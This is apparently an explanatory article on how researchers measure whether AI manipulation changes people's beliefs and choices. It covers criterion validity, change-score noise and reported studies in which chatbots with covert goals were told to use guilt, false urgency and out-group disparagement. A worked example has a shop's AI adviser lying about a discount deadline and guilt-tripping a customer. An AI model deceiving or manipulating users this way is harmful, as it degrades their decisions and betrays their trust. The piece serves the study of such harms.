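# Measuring whether AI manipulation worked: outcomes, durability, demand effects and self-report

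## What an outcome criterion is and why a manipulation detector needs one

A manipulation detector is a classifier, usually a prompted language model, that flags manipulative tactics in a conversation. Researchers use detectors to estimate how often a chatbot uses guilt, fear or false deadlines. A flag describes only the text of the conversation, so researchers usually need an experiment with human participants to measure how the conversation affected the person who took part. That measured effect serves as an outcome criterion when researchers check the detector's flags against it.

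Suppose a bus driver who sleeps badly asks an online shop's AI adviser what to take. The shop sells two tablets. Tablet A puts 90% of users to sleep within 15 to 20 minutes, but 30% of users feel groggy for two or three hours the next morning. Tablet B takes 60 to 90 minutes to work and has few side effects. (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) described two such tablets to participants in a Google DeepMind experiment, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.) The shop has instructed the adviser to sell tablet A. The adviser falsely tells the driver that the discount ends at midnight. It adds that her children deserve a mother who isn't exhausted, and that the reviewers who complain of grogginess have a grudge against the manufacturer. She orders tablet A.

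Neither the transcript nor the driver's order is enough to show that the adviser manipulated her. The transcript contains several manipulative cues, meaning tactics visible in the text: false urgency, an appeal to guilt, and an attempt to make her doubt the information around her. All three are among the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues had a language model look for. But the driver may have ignored every one of them. Someone who lies awake until two in the morning may well want the fast tablet whatever an adviser writes, and she may have decided on it while reading the product page. We also don't know from her order what she would have bought without the conversation.

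### Manipulation, rational persuasion and deception

Akbulut and colleagues build on definitions from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). That paper defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist, and the term covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, as the midnight deadline does. The remark about the children can be manipulation even if it instils no false belief, because it exploits guilt. If the adviser had set out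 the 15 minutes and the 30% and recommended tablet A to someone with free mornings, that would have been rational persuasion.

Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

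Philosophers also disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with some cases. One influential version of the bypassing-reason account holds that manipulation is hidden influence, but people can hardly miss being nagged or guilt-tripped. The trickery account covers guilt trips that induce excessive guilt, but has trouble with peer pressure. Most writers who describe manipulation as pressure mean only that some manipulation takes that form. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen deny that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation, and Cohen thinks there is no clear boundary between manipulative and ordinary influence.

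Several definitions of manipulation also require intent, which is hard to establish in a language model. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed proposals along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and found no consensus definition. So two competent teams could build detectors on different definitions and disagree about the remark on the driver's children, and they could not settle the disagreement by rereading the transcript.

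### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt to bypass a person's capacity to reason, and by their definition all manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and that change is against the person's interest.

The driver may or may not suffer outcome harm. If she is among the 30%, she starts the morning shift groggy. If she is not, she has slept well on a tablet that the adviser used manipulation to sell her, which is process harm without outcome harm. Outcome harm can also occur without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded, by good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The distinction also matters legally, since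 the EU AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

A detector's input is the transcript, which records only part of the process and not the outcome. Whether something bypassed the driver's reasoning depends on how she deliberated, but the transcript contains only the adviser's messages and what she typed back. A false deadline looks the same there whether or not she believed it. Treating a high flag rate as a sign that users are being harmed means inferring the outcome from the process. That inference could be sound, but it needs evidence, and Akbulut and colleagues found in experiments with 10,101 people that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether the manipulation succeeded.

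### Criterion validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with mental tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) described the standard procedure, in which the investigator gives the test, independently measures the thing of interest in the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The independent measure is the criterion, and criterion validity is the degree to which the test agrees with it. The investigator is studying predictive validity if the criterion is measured later, as job performance is after an aptitude test, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. For a manipulation detector, the flags are the test score and the effect on the person is the criterion.

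An easier criterion to apply is human judgement, where people read the transcripts and mark the manipulative passages. Akbulut and colleagues checked their detector against such labels. On a set of clear positive and negative examples labelled by outside experts, the detector was right 94.8% of the time. On a second set, made up largely of borderline passages, its accuracy against two human raters fell to 57.3%. They then had experts label a small sample of the borderline passages and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between experts and the detector, and −0.046 between experts and lay raters, who therefore agreed no more than chance would produce. The sample was small and the passages were hard by design, so these figures understate how well people would agree on ordinary text. But they do show that whether a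 passage is labelled manipulative can depend on who labels it.

Better agreement would not solve the deeper problem, which is that a labeller reads the same transcript as the detector and has no other information about what happened to the driver. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a close parallel, in which an investigator wants to know whether the way patients copy a figure of dots reveals "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. When asked why he rated one easy-going patient as rigid, the psychiatrist explains that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting the dots while copying them may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychiatrist's rating is therefore a second test, treated as the criterion only out of habit.

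Expert labels are still useful as a starting point for a detector. Cronbach and Meehl point out that the thermometer started from the human sense of hot and cold, a poor measure that it later replaced, and that people first trusted the Binet intelligence scale because it agreed with schoolteachers. Labels can also show whether a detector detects guilt appeals, but not how those appeals affect people.

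### How an experiment measures the effect of a conversation

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm based on the same comparison, in which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. They also explain that the person's earlier state is a poor substitute for what would have happened otherwise, because people change their minds without being manipulated, and many of those changes are for the better.

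Nobody can observe the same driver both with and without the conversation. Researchers therefore randomly assign people either to talk to the persuasive adviser (the treatment group) or to do something else (the control group), so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Often the control group has a neutral conversation with an AI about an unrelated topic. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the persuasive effect. It includes the effect of everything the adviser did, including honest argument.

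In a hypothetical study, 400 people rate their preference on a scale from 0 (certainly tablet B) to 100 (certainly tablet A) before and after a conversation. Half talk to the adviser, and the other half have a neutral conversation.

| Group | Mean before | Mean after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (200 people) | 48 | 61 | +13 |
| Control (200 people) | 48 | 52 | +4 |

The persuasive effect is 13 − 4 = 9 percentage points. Here, a percentage point is one point on the 0–100 scale. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as placing an order, it is one per cent of the participants. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed all 13 points to the adviser, including the 4 by which people moved towards tablet A anyway.

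To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their mean. If the standard deviation here is 25 points, the effect is 9 / 25 = 0.36 standard deviations.

Random assignment does not balance two groups perfectly, so a result also needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the experiment. Using the final ratings alone, the interval in this example runs from about 4 to 14 points. Most of the spread in final ratings comes from preferences people already had, so adjusting for the ratings taken beforehand narrows the interval. If the ratings before and after correlate at 0.8, the interval shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, to roughly 6 to 12 points. Many persuasion experiments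 therefore measure opinion twice, even though a single measurement at the end would be valid under random assignment.

This kind of result fits criterion validity awkwardly, because Cronbach and Meehl's procedure calls for a criterion score for every person and an experiment yields an average for a group. If the driver goes from 40 to 80, the experiment does not show how far she would have moved after a chat about football. Sorting the finished conversations by their number of flags does not solve this, because a stubborn customer may provoke the adviser into more pressure. Many flags would then coincide with little change of mind, even if the pressure worked. A cleaner design assigns people at random to advisers that use different amounts of manipulation and checks whether the detector's flag rate rises with the average effect.

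### Manipulation that fails

A principled objection to using an outcome criterion is that an attempt at manipulation can fail and still be manipulative. Suppose the driver laughs at the midnight deadline and closes the window. She has bought nothing and believes nothing new, but the adviser's messages were as manipulative as if they had worked. Some philosophers' definitions allow for this. Robert Noggle (1996) defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them, and Joel Rudinow (1978) likewise gave conditions for *attempting* to manipulate. But usage varies, even within Noggle's own work. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a means by which a person "is gotten to do something", which implies that it worked.

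Manipulation that succeeds and benefits its target raises the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. The result is good, but it still seems that he should have helped her honestly if he could. Few if any philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. If manipulation can be wrong even when it has no effect or a good one, no measured outcome can define it.

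This seems correct as a point about definition, and using an outcome criterion does not require disputing it. Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for counting cues before a model's release. First, attempts can harm people regardless of their impact, which is a reason that needs no outcome data. Second, cues may predict outcomes, in which case developers could use them to estimate a model's manipulative impact before anyone is exposed to it. This prediction could be wrong, and testing it requires measuring what happens to people but not agreeing on what manipulation is. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks wants to know who will do the job well and has no interest in the blocks themselves. The test is worth giving to the extent that it predicts job performance.

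Cronbach and Meehl warn that when two measures that should correlate do not, the result alone does not show whether the fault lies in the first measure, the second, or the theory connecting them. If a detector failed to predict the outcome, it might be misreading the text, the experiment might have measured the wrong outcome or measured it too soon, or guilt and false urgency might move people less than the theory supposes. The adviser's midnight deadline would still be unacceptable in all of these cases, and a shop can forbid it without running an experiment. But the shop could not cite a falling flag rate as evidence that its customers were being harmed less.

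## How well flagged tactics have matched measured effects

In nine experiments published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues found that when an AI used far more manipulative cues, it was often no more effective at changing what participants believed or did. They counted the cues in messages from Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's language models, and separately measured participants' beliefs and behaviour afterwards. If a detector's flags tracked these effects, the AI should have changed more minds when it drew more flags.

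### Design of the DeepMind experiments

The researchers recruited 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. In each country, they ran three experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they gave their opinion on a local controversy, such as whether British police should be allowed to use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health, they chose between two supplements.

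The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- **Told to manipulate.** The AI had a covert goal, such as moving the person towards tablet A, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Goal only.** The AI had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
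- **Cards.** Participants turned over static cards that favoured one side. In the sleep experiment, for example, they read three good reviews of one tablet and three bad reviews of the other.

The cards were themselves persuasive, so this control condition differs from a neutral conversation. The comparison measures how much the AI adds to one-sided reading material, and that addition looks smaller where the cards work well. Both AIs hid their goal, so neither was an honest persuader.

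Participants gave their view again after at least five exchanges with the AI, or after the cards. The researchers turned the two ratings into a yes-or-no outcome. For participants who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards, the outcome was whether they crossed the midpoint (a "flipped" belief). For those who started neutral or on the same side, it was whether they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale (a "strengthened" belief). For example, a driver who started at 60 in favour of tablet A would need to reach 80. Participants also made two choices about real actions, such as signing a petition and giving up part of their bonus.

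A language model, prompted with examples, judged whether each AI message contained any of eight cues: false urgency, guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, pressure to conform, "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging an out-group), doubt about one's own perception, and doubt about one's environment (such as the news or other people). To check the judge, the researchers collected 5,401 labels on 499 AI messages from 271 conversations. On clear examples, 93% of the judge's flags were correct and it caught 94% of the real cues. On the set of mostly borderline passages, human raters agreed with about 70% of its flags. The researchers counted cues only in policy conversations because they had validated the judge on those.

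### More cues, but often no larger effect

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of messages from the AI told to manipulate contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% from the goal-only AI. The table shows the share of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the researchers' counts. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least that large between the two AI conditions if they did not really differ, adjusted for multiple comparisons. Researchers conventionally call a value below 0.05 significant.

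| Subject and outcome | Told to manipulate | Goal only | Cards | p, between the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% | 0.79 |
| Policy: flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% | 0.40 |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% | 0.55 |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% | 1.00 |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% | 0.016 |
| Finance: flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% | 0.44 |
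| Finance: sought advice | 20% | 19% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% | 0.32 |
| Health: strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% | 0.025 |
| Health: flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% | 0.0001 |
| Health: sought advice | 21% | 21% | 20% | 0.99 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% | 0.72 |

Nine of the twelve comparisons between the two AIs show no significant difference. The three exceptions all concern beliefs. In finance, the AI told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing preferences than the goal-only AI did, but flipped about as many. In health, it both strengthened and flipped more preferences than the goal-only AI. The goal-only AI strengthened fewer health preferences than the cards did.

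These exceptions don't show that manipulative cues work, because they come from the two subjects in which nobody counted cues. They also have other possible causes. Participants in the health experiments rated the goal-only AI as less knowledgeable (2.8 against 3.3 on a five-point scale), less helpful and more repetitive than the AI told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety guardrails on health made the conversations duller. If so, the instruction to manipulate may have helped partly by making the conversations livelier.

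The two AIs may also differ in effect even though the experiment found no significant difference. Before rounding, the AI told to manipulate was ahead on all twelve outcomes, though only very slightly on some. Several of the outcomes come from the same people, so the twelve results are not independent, but a small real advantage would produce this pattern. For flipped policy beliefs, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two AIs runs from 2 percentage points in favour of the goal-only AI to 10 in favour of the AI told to manipulate. The experiment therefore rules out a very large benefit from the extra cues but not a moderate one.

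The amount of manipulation was also modest. In a conversation with five AI messages, a rate of 30.3% means about 1.5 flagged messages, and a rate of 8.8% means about 0.4. In effect, the policy experiments tested the effect of about one more flagged message per conversation when the AI already argues for one side.

Outcomes differed between countries for every subject and measure, and Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons show that people in different countries changed their answers or took the offered action at different rates. Because they pool all three conditions, including the cards, they don't show that the AI had a larger effect in one country than in another.

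### Which cues went with more change

Akbulut and colleagues also correlated the presence of each cue with each outcome within the policy conversations. Belief change was less likely in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where the AI maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about the person's environment. No cue was significantly associated with what people did.

The word "significant" means little here. About 1,340 AI conversations could count towards strengthened policy beliefs and about 1,040 towards flipped ones. With so many, a correlation of roughly 0.06 passes the usual threshold, although a correlation of that size accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in outcomes. The researchers also did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would make 32 tests, of which one or two would come out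 significant by chance alone. (The true number is smaller if some cues were too rare to include.)

King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes", but that this needs further research. The correlations fit that claim for othering and doubt about one's environment, but went in the opposite direction for fear and guilt. A single flag rate would hide this difference. If the AI replaced a guilt appeal with a slur on an out-group, its flag rate would stay the same, but these correlations, if they held up, would predict more belief change.

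### The same comparison in everyday advice

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) compared flags with outcomes in a different setting. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for advice on everyday questions such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Depending on the condition, the AI had no hidden incentive, a harmful one (such as making the person dependent on it) or a benevolent one. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

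The researchers then used prompts from existing detection frameworks to score every conversation, and correlated the scores with the size of each person's change. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none of them significant. These included scores from a detector of mental manipulation (−0.02), a detector developed on courtroom dialogue (0.04) and a flag for any unethical persuasion strategy (−0.02). The exception was a 1-to-5 rating of how persuasive the AI was overall, at 0.14. That rating covers persuasive force of any kind, including good arguments.

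The comparison is weaker because Shen and colleagues used the absolute size of the change, so a user who reacts against the AI and drops 20 points counts the same as one who rises by 20. This should make a link easier to find if manipulative tactics persuade some people and repel others, but it blurs the link if the tactics reliably push people in one direction. For the persuasiveness rating, the researchers also report the correlation with signed change, which was even lower, at 0.10.

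### Three explanations for the weak match

The judge may flag harmless messages and miss manipulative ones. Its low accuracy on borderline passages means such errors could plausibly explain mismatches between flags and effects in single conversations. They cannot explain why the two AIs changed policy beliefs about equally often, because that comparison does not use the flags. The researchers gave the two AIs different instructions, randomly assigned people to them and counted who changed their mind. Judge error would matter there only if the AI had ignored its instructions and the extra cues the judge flagged were not real, which is hard to believe given the gap of 30.3% against 8.8%.

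Alternatively, the cues may not work, or may add little to a one-sided argument. The policy results fit this, and so does an earlier experiment. According to Shen and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues (2025) found that an AI with a covert incentive steered people's financial and emotional decisions nearly as well as one that also had explicit psychological strategies. A guilt appeal takes up space that the AI could have given to a fact or a reason, and some people resent it, so adding more cues could leave the total effect unchanged even if a few of them work.

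*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. It tested an interface that points out an AI's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the AI's objective, and those with it moved 3.3. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The size of the reduction suggests that the tactics had helped persuade people, but a warning can also make people distrust everything an AI writes, including its sound arguments. A third group that saw the same warnings on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the reduction depends on flagging the right ones.

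The remaining explanation is that the cues work and the detector finds them, but the outcome measure is too poor to show the link.

### Why one person's change is a poor criterion

If the driver's preference for tablet A rises from 40 to 80, her change score is 40. A criterion needs her causal effect instead, which nobody can observe. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (2020) writes a person's final score as a sum of three parts:

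final score = starting score + change without the treatment + effect of the treatment

The driver's change score combines the change that would have happened anyway with the conversation's effect, and nobody can separate the two for one person. She might have risen to 60 anyway after thinking about her early shifts. Researchers also can't find out whether the people who would have changed anyway are the ones the conversation affects most, because they would have to observe the same people both with and without it.

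Ratings also contain error. If asked twice in ten minutes, the driver might answer 40 and then 47 without having changed her mind. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance across people that reflects real differences between them. The difference between two ratings is less reliable than the ratings themselves because it contains the errors of both. Cronbach later wrote about this problem with Lita Furby, in work that *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) describes as a classic warning about gain scores.

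If the two ratings are equally reliable, have the same variance and have unrelated errors, then

reliability of the change score = (reliability − pre-post correlation) / (1 − pre-post correlation)

where the pre-post correlation is the correlation between people's ratings before and after. Assume a reliability of 0.9 and a pre-post correlation of 0.85. Set the variance of each rating to 1, so that each contains 0.1 of error variance. The difference between them then has 0.2 of error variance and a total variance of 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 0.3. Two thirds of the variation in change scores is error, and the reliability is (0.9 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85) = 0.33.

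So a rating that is 90% signal yields a change score that is 33% signal. This happens because people mostly keep the ranking they started with. Subtracting the first rating from the second removes those stable differences between people and leaves the errors. A high pre-post correlation therefore makes comparisons between groups more precise but makes measurements of one person's change less reliable.

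A noisy outcome lowers any correlation with it, and so does a noisy detector. The attenuation formula states by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(detector reliability × outcome reliability)

If the detector's reliability is 0.7, the change measure's reliability is 0.33, and the true correlation between manipulation and change is 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.33) = 0.24.

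Two things lower the expected correlation further in the DeepMind setting. First, the 0.5 above refers to real change, which includes change that would have happened anyway. Suppose instead that manipulation correlates at 0.5 with the causal effect, which accounts for half of the variance in real change, and that the other half is unrelated to both. The expected correlation then falls to 0.24 × √0.5 = 0.17. Second, the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticises this practice in studies of AI influence because it misses subtler changes. Yes-or-no coding counts a move from 49 to 51 as a flip but not a move from 5 to 45. Splitting a normally distributed outcome at the median multiplies its correlations by about 0.8, which lowers 0.17 to 0.14.

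All the values used here are assumptions, and the estimated share of error in change scores is sensitive to them. Change scores had standard deviations of roughly 22 to 25 points in the studies by Shen and colleagues and in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. With standard deviations of 22 for change scores and 25 for single ratings, error would make up about a quarter of the variance in change if single ratings had a reliability of 0.9, and the change scores would be quite usable. If the reliability was 0.7, which is plausible for one question answered on a slider, error would make up more than three quarters.

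Researchers can estimate this error from a control group. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a study of empathy training, measured how much control participants' scores fluctuated from one conversation to the next and counted a trainee as improved only if the gain exceeded 1.96 standard errors. On a preference scale with a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.9, the equivalent threshold would be about 22 points. The driver's 40 points would exceed it, which would show that her preference had really changed, but not that the adviser had changed it.

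### How much noise can explain

Noise probably contributes to the weak correlations but is unlikely to explain them fully. Even the attenuated value of 0.14 would be easy to detect in more than a thousand conversations. For the eight insignificant scores that Shen and colleagues tested, the 95% confidence intervals have upper limits of about 0.10 or lower. Reducing a strong true link to that level would take even more noise than in the example above.

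Shen and colleagues also found that the change scores were partly predictable. They gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.38 to 0.46 and were typically off by 14 to 17 points. No predictor can correlate strongly with pure error, so this is some evidence that the outcome contains a good deal of signal. The evidence is limited because the researchers computed both the predicted and the actual change by subtracting the same first rating. If someone's first rating happens to be too low, both changes come out too high, which raises the correlation even if the model has learned nothing from the conversation. The models also saw the user's own messages, in which the user may mention a change of mind, and a manipulation detector has no reason to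 count those messages.

Random error pulls correlations towards zero but can't turn a positive link into a negative one, so it doesn't explain the negative results for fear and guilt. Those results could be chance findings among many tests, or the appeals could put people off. The AI may also have used these appeals more with stubborn participants, since the researchers randomised its instructions but not the individual cues. Some evidence suggests that flag rates depend on the listener. When the researchers replaced participants with simulated ones, the rate for the AI told to manipulate rose from 30.3% to 64.5%, which they attribute mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave.

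*Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) warns that in a non-randomised comparison like this one, an analysis of change scores can give an effect the wrong sign. *Conditioning on the pre-test versus gain score modeling* (2021) explains that adjusting for the first rating instead of subtracting it does not fully solve the problem, because error in that rating weakens the adjustment. No adjustment for the first rating can account for stubbornness that appears only during the conversation.

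### Comparing whole conditions instead

Comparing the average change in whole conditions avoids most of these difficulties. Individual errors largely cancel out. If change scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 600 people has a standard error of about 1 point. Change that would have happened anyway cancels out between the conditions, so the difference in mean change between two randomised groups equals the treatment effect, as *Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post design with one post-treatment measurement* (2020) sets out. Stubborn participants don't distort the comparison either, because each condition has a similar proportion of them.

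Correlating flag rates with average effects leaves few data points, because each condition provides only one. The policy experiments contain more than two thousand AI conversations but only two AI conditions, and a correlation computed from two points is always 1 or −1. Splitting the conditions by country gives six points, which is still very few. A researcher would need many conditions with different amounts of manipulation. With 20 conditions, a correlation would have to exceed 0.44 to be significant. At 600 people per condition, the study would need 12,000 participants, more than Google DeepMind recruited for all nine experiments.

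The conditions also differed in several ways at once. The AI told to manipulate differed from the goal-only AI in its guilt appeals, threats and slurs, and only the latter was told not to deceive. In health, the manipulative AI was apparently also more pleasant to talk to. Any of these differences could explain a difference in outcomes. To measure the effect of guilt appeals, researchers would have to vary only those, and even then they could not be sure that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same.

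A match between flags and effects across conditions also does not show that they match in single conversations. Suppose that across 20 versions of the shop's adviser, those with more flags sold more of tablet A. The shop could then use the flag rate to choose between versions. But it could not conclude from five flags in the driver's transcript that the adviser had changed her decision, because a version may draw many flags with all its customers and change the decisions of only a few.

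## Measuring changes in belief and in choice

When researchers report that an AI changed people's beliefs, they may mean any of four things. People may agree more with an opinion, such as that tablet A is the better choice for them. They may become more confident that a factual claim is true. They may change sides, so that someone who leaned towards tablet B now leans towards tablet A. Or their beliefs may become more or less accurate, which researchers can establish only if they know the right answer. A single conversation can have a large effect on one measure and none on another, so whether a detector looks valid can depend on the measure chosen.

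### One participant, four measures

Suppose the bus driver rates two statements from 0 to 100 before and after she talks to the shop's adviser.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Tablet A is the better choice for me" | 25 | 45 |
| "Most people who take tablet A wake up without grogginess" | 40 | 60 |

Her agreement with the opinion rose by 20 points, which counts as a success for the adviser, but she has not changed sides, because a rating of 45 still favours tablet B. Her confidence in the factual statement also rose by 20 points, which took her across the midpoint. This brought her closer to the truth, since 70% of users do not feel groggy. The adviser did this by falsely telling her that the reviewers who complain have a grudge. A researcher who counted manipulation as successful only if it made people's beliefs less accurate would record this as a failure.

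The choice of measure affects real results too. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a slider before and after reading an AI's response. They could not choose 50, so everyone had to take a side. Very confident responses moved people towards the AI's position but were less effective at making them change sides. A study that counted only changes of side would have underestimated the effect of the confident tone. Some participants moved away from the AI's position, which would have looked like resistance from the ratings alone. But the researchers also asked participants what they thought the AI was arguing, and found that those who moved away had often misread which side it was on.

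*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports both the average change in agreement and the share of opponents who switched sides. Participants in the UK rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI raised agreement by about 14 percentage points compared with a neutral conversation. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. That figure includes people who would have crossed the midpoint anyway, so it is fairer to compare it with the 24% to 34% of opponents whom the various groups of human persuaders won over.

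### Faults of the before-and-after rating

Besides random error, the 0–100 rating has systematic faults, including a ceiling effect. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most 10 points, however persuasive the AI is. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. They suggest that part of this difference may arise because people who agreed more at the start had less room to rise. The same AI may therefore look less persuasive when tested on popular policies than on divisive ones.

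Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as strengthened if the person's rating moves at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. This allows for the limited room to rise near the top, but it means a person who starts at 96 needs to rise by only 2 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.9, the typical random error in a single rating is 25 × √0.1, or about 8 points. Errors are probably smaller near the end of the scale, but a 2-point rise could still easily happen by chance.

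People with extreme first ratings also tend to give less extreme ones the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An extreme rating often owes something to chance, such as a passing mood, and chance is unlikely to push the same person equally far in the same direction twice. Assume that the average rating is 50, that ratings are equally spread out both times, and that the two correlate at 0.85. Without any persuasion,

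expected second rating = 50 + 0.85 × (first rating − 50)

People who start at 20 will then average 24.5, and people who start at 80 will average 75.5. Even if an adviser who argued for high ratings influenced no one, the adviser would seem to have won over some opponents and put off some supporters. A control group removes this drift too, if researchers compare opponents in the treatment group with opponents in the control group. Comparing them with the whole control group would leave the 4.5-point drift in the estimated effect.

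A control group does not correct for anchoring on the first answer. A person who has just answered 40 may stay close to 40 to seem consistent, even if the conversation has changed her mind. If everyone reports only half of their real change, the measured effect will be half the true effect, even after subtracting the control group's change.

Researchers can test for anchoring by leaving out the first question for a random subset of participants. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the two designs in six studies. The results tended to be the same, but asking twice made them much more precise. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, made the same comparison in six political experiments with 13,163 American adults. They found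 that asking twice shrank the measured effects consistently but slightly, and they still recommend it for most research. By their account of the earlier study, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people if researchers ask the question only at the end, but 200 to 600 if they ask it before and after.

There is evidence that asking for people's opinions both before and after a persuasive message increases the measured effect rather than reducing it. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested the "opinion anchor" hypothesis against a rival hypothesis that people who are asked again after receiving new information take this as an invitation to revise their opinion. They found larger effects when the same people answered before and after arguments about statehood for Washington, D.C., and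 about drug prices. A persuasive chat between two identical questions resembles this design more closely than it resembles Jordan and colleagues' experiments, half of which varied only the wording of a question. AI persuasion studies that ask twice may therefore overstate their effects. Researchers could test this by omitting the first question for a random quarter of participants, which would reduce precision modestly.

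### What questions with a known right answer add

An honest adviser and a liar who each move people by 15 points get the same result on an opinion scale. The results of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that ratings are insensitive to this difference in practice. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%.

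In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 two-choice questions with right answers, mostly on physics and probability. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The researchers chose which answer the adviser would argue for, so they could record how far people moved towards the adviser's answer and whether this made them right or wrong.

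Movement towards the AI's position and movement towards the truth can differ widely. Suppose an AI argues for the right answer in half of its conversations and for the wrong one in the other half, and always moves people 20 points towards its answer. The average movement towards the AI is 20 points, but the average movement towards the truth is zero. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the AI had no effect, while one who looked only at movement towards the AI would not learn that it had misled half of the participants.

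When participants received no feedback on their answers, an AI with a record of arguing for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an AI with a record of arguing for right ones. With feedback after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. Jones and colleagues also found only limited evidence that true positions are easier to argue for than false ones. In conversations, true positions had an advantage only if participants were already very confident in their first answer.

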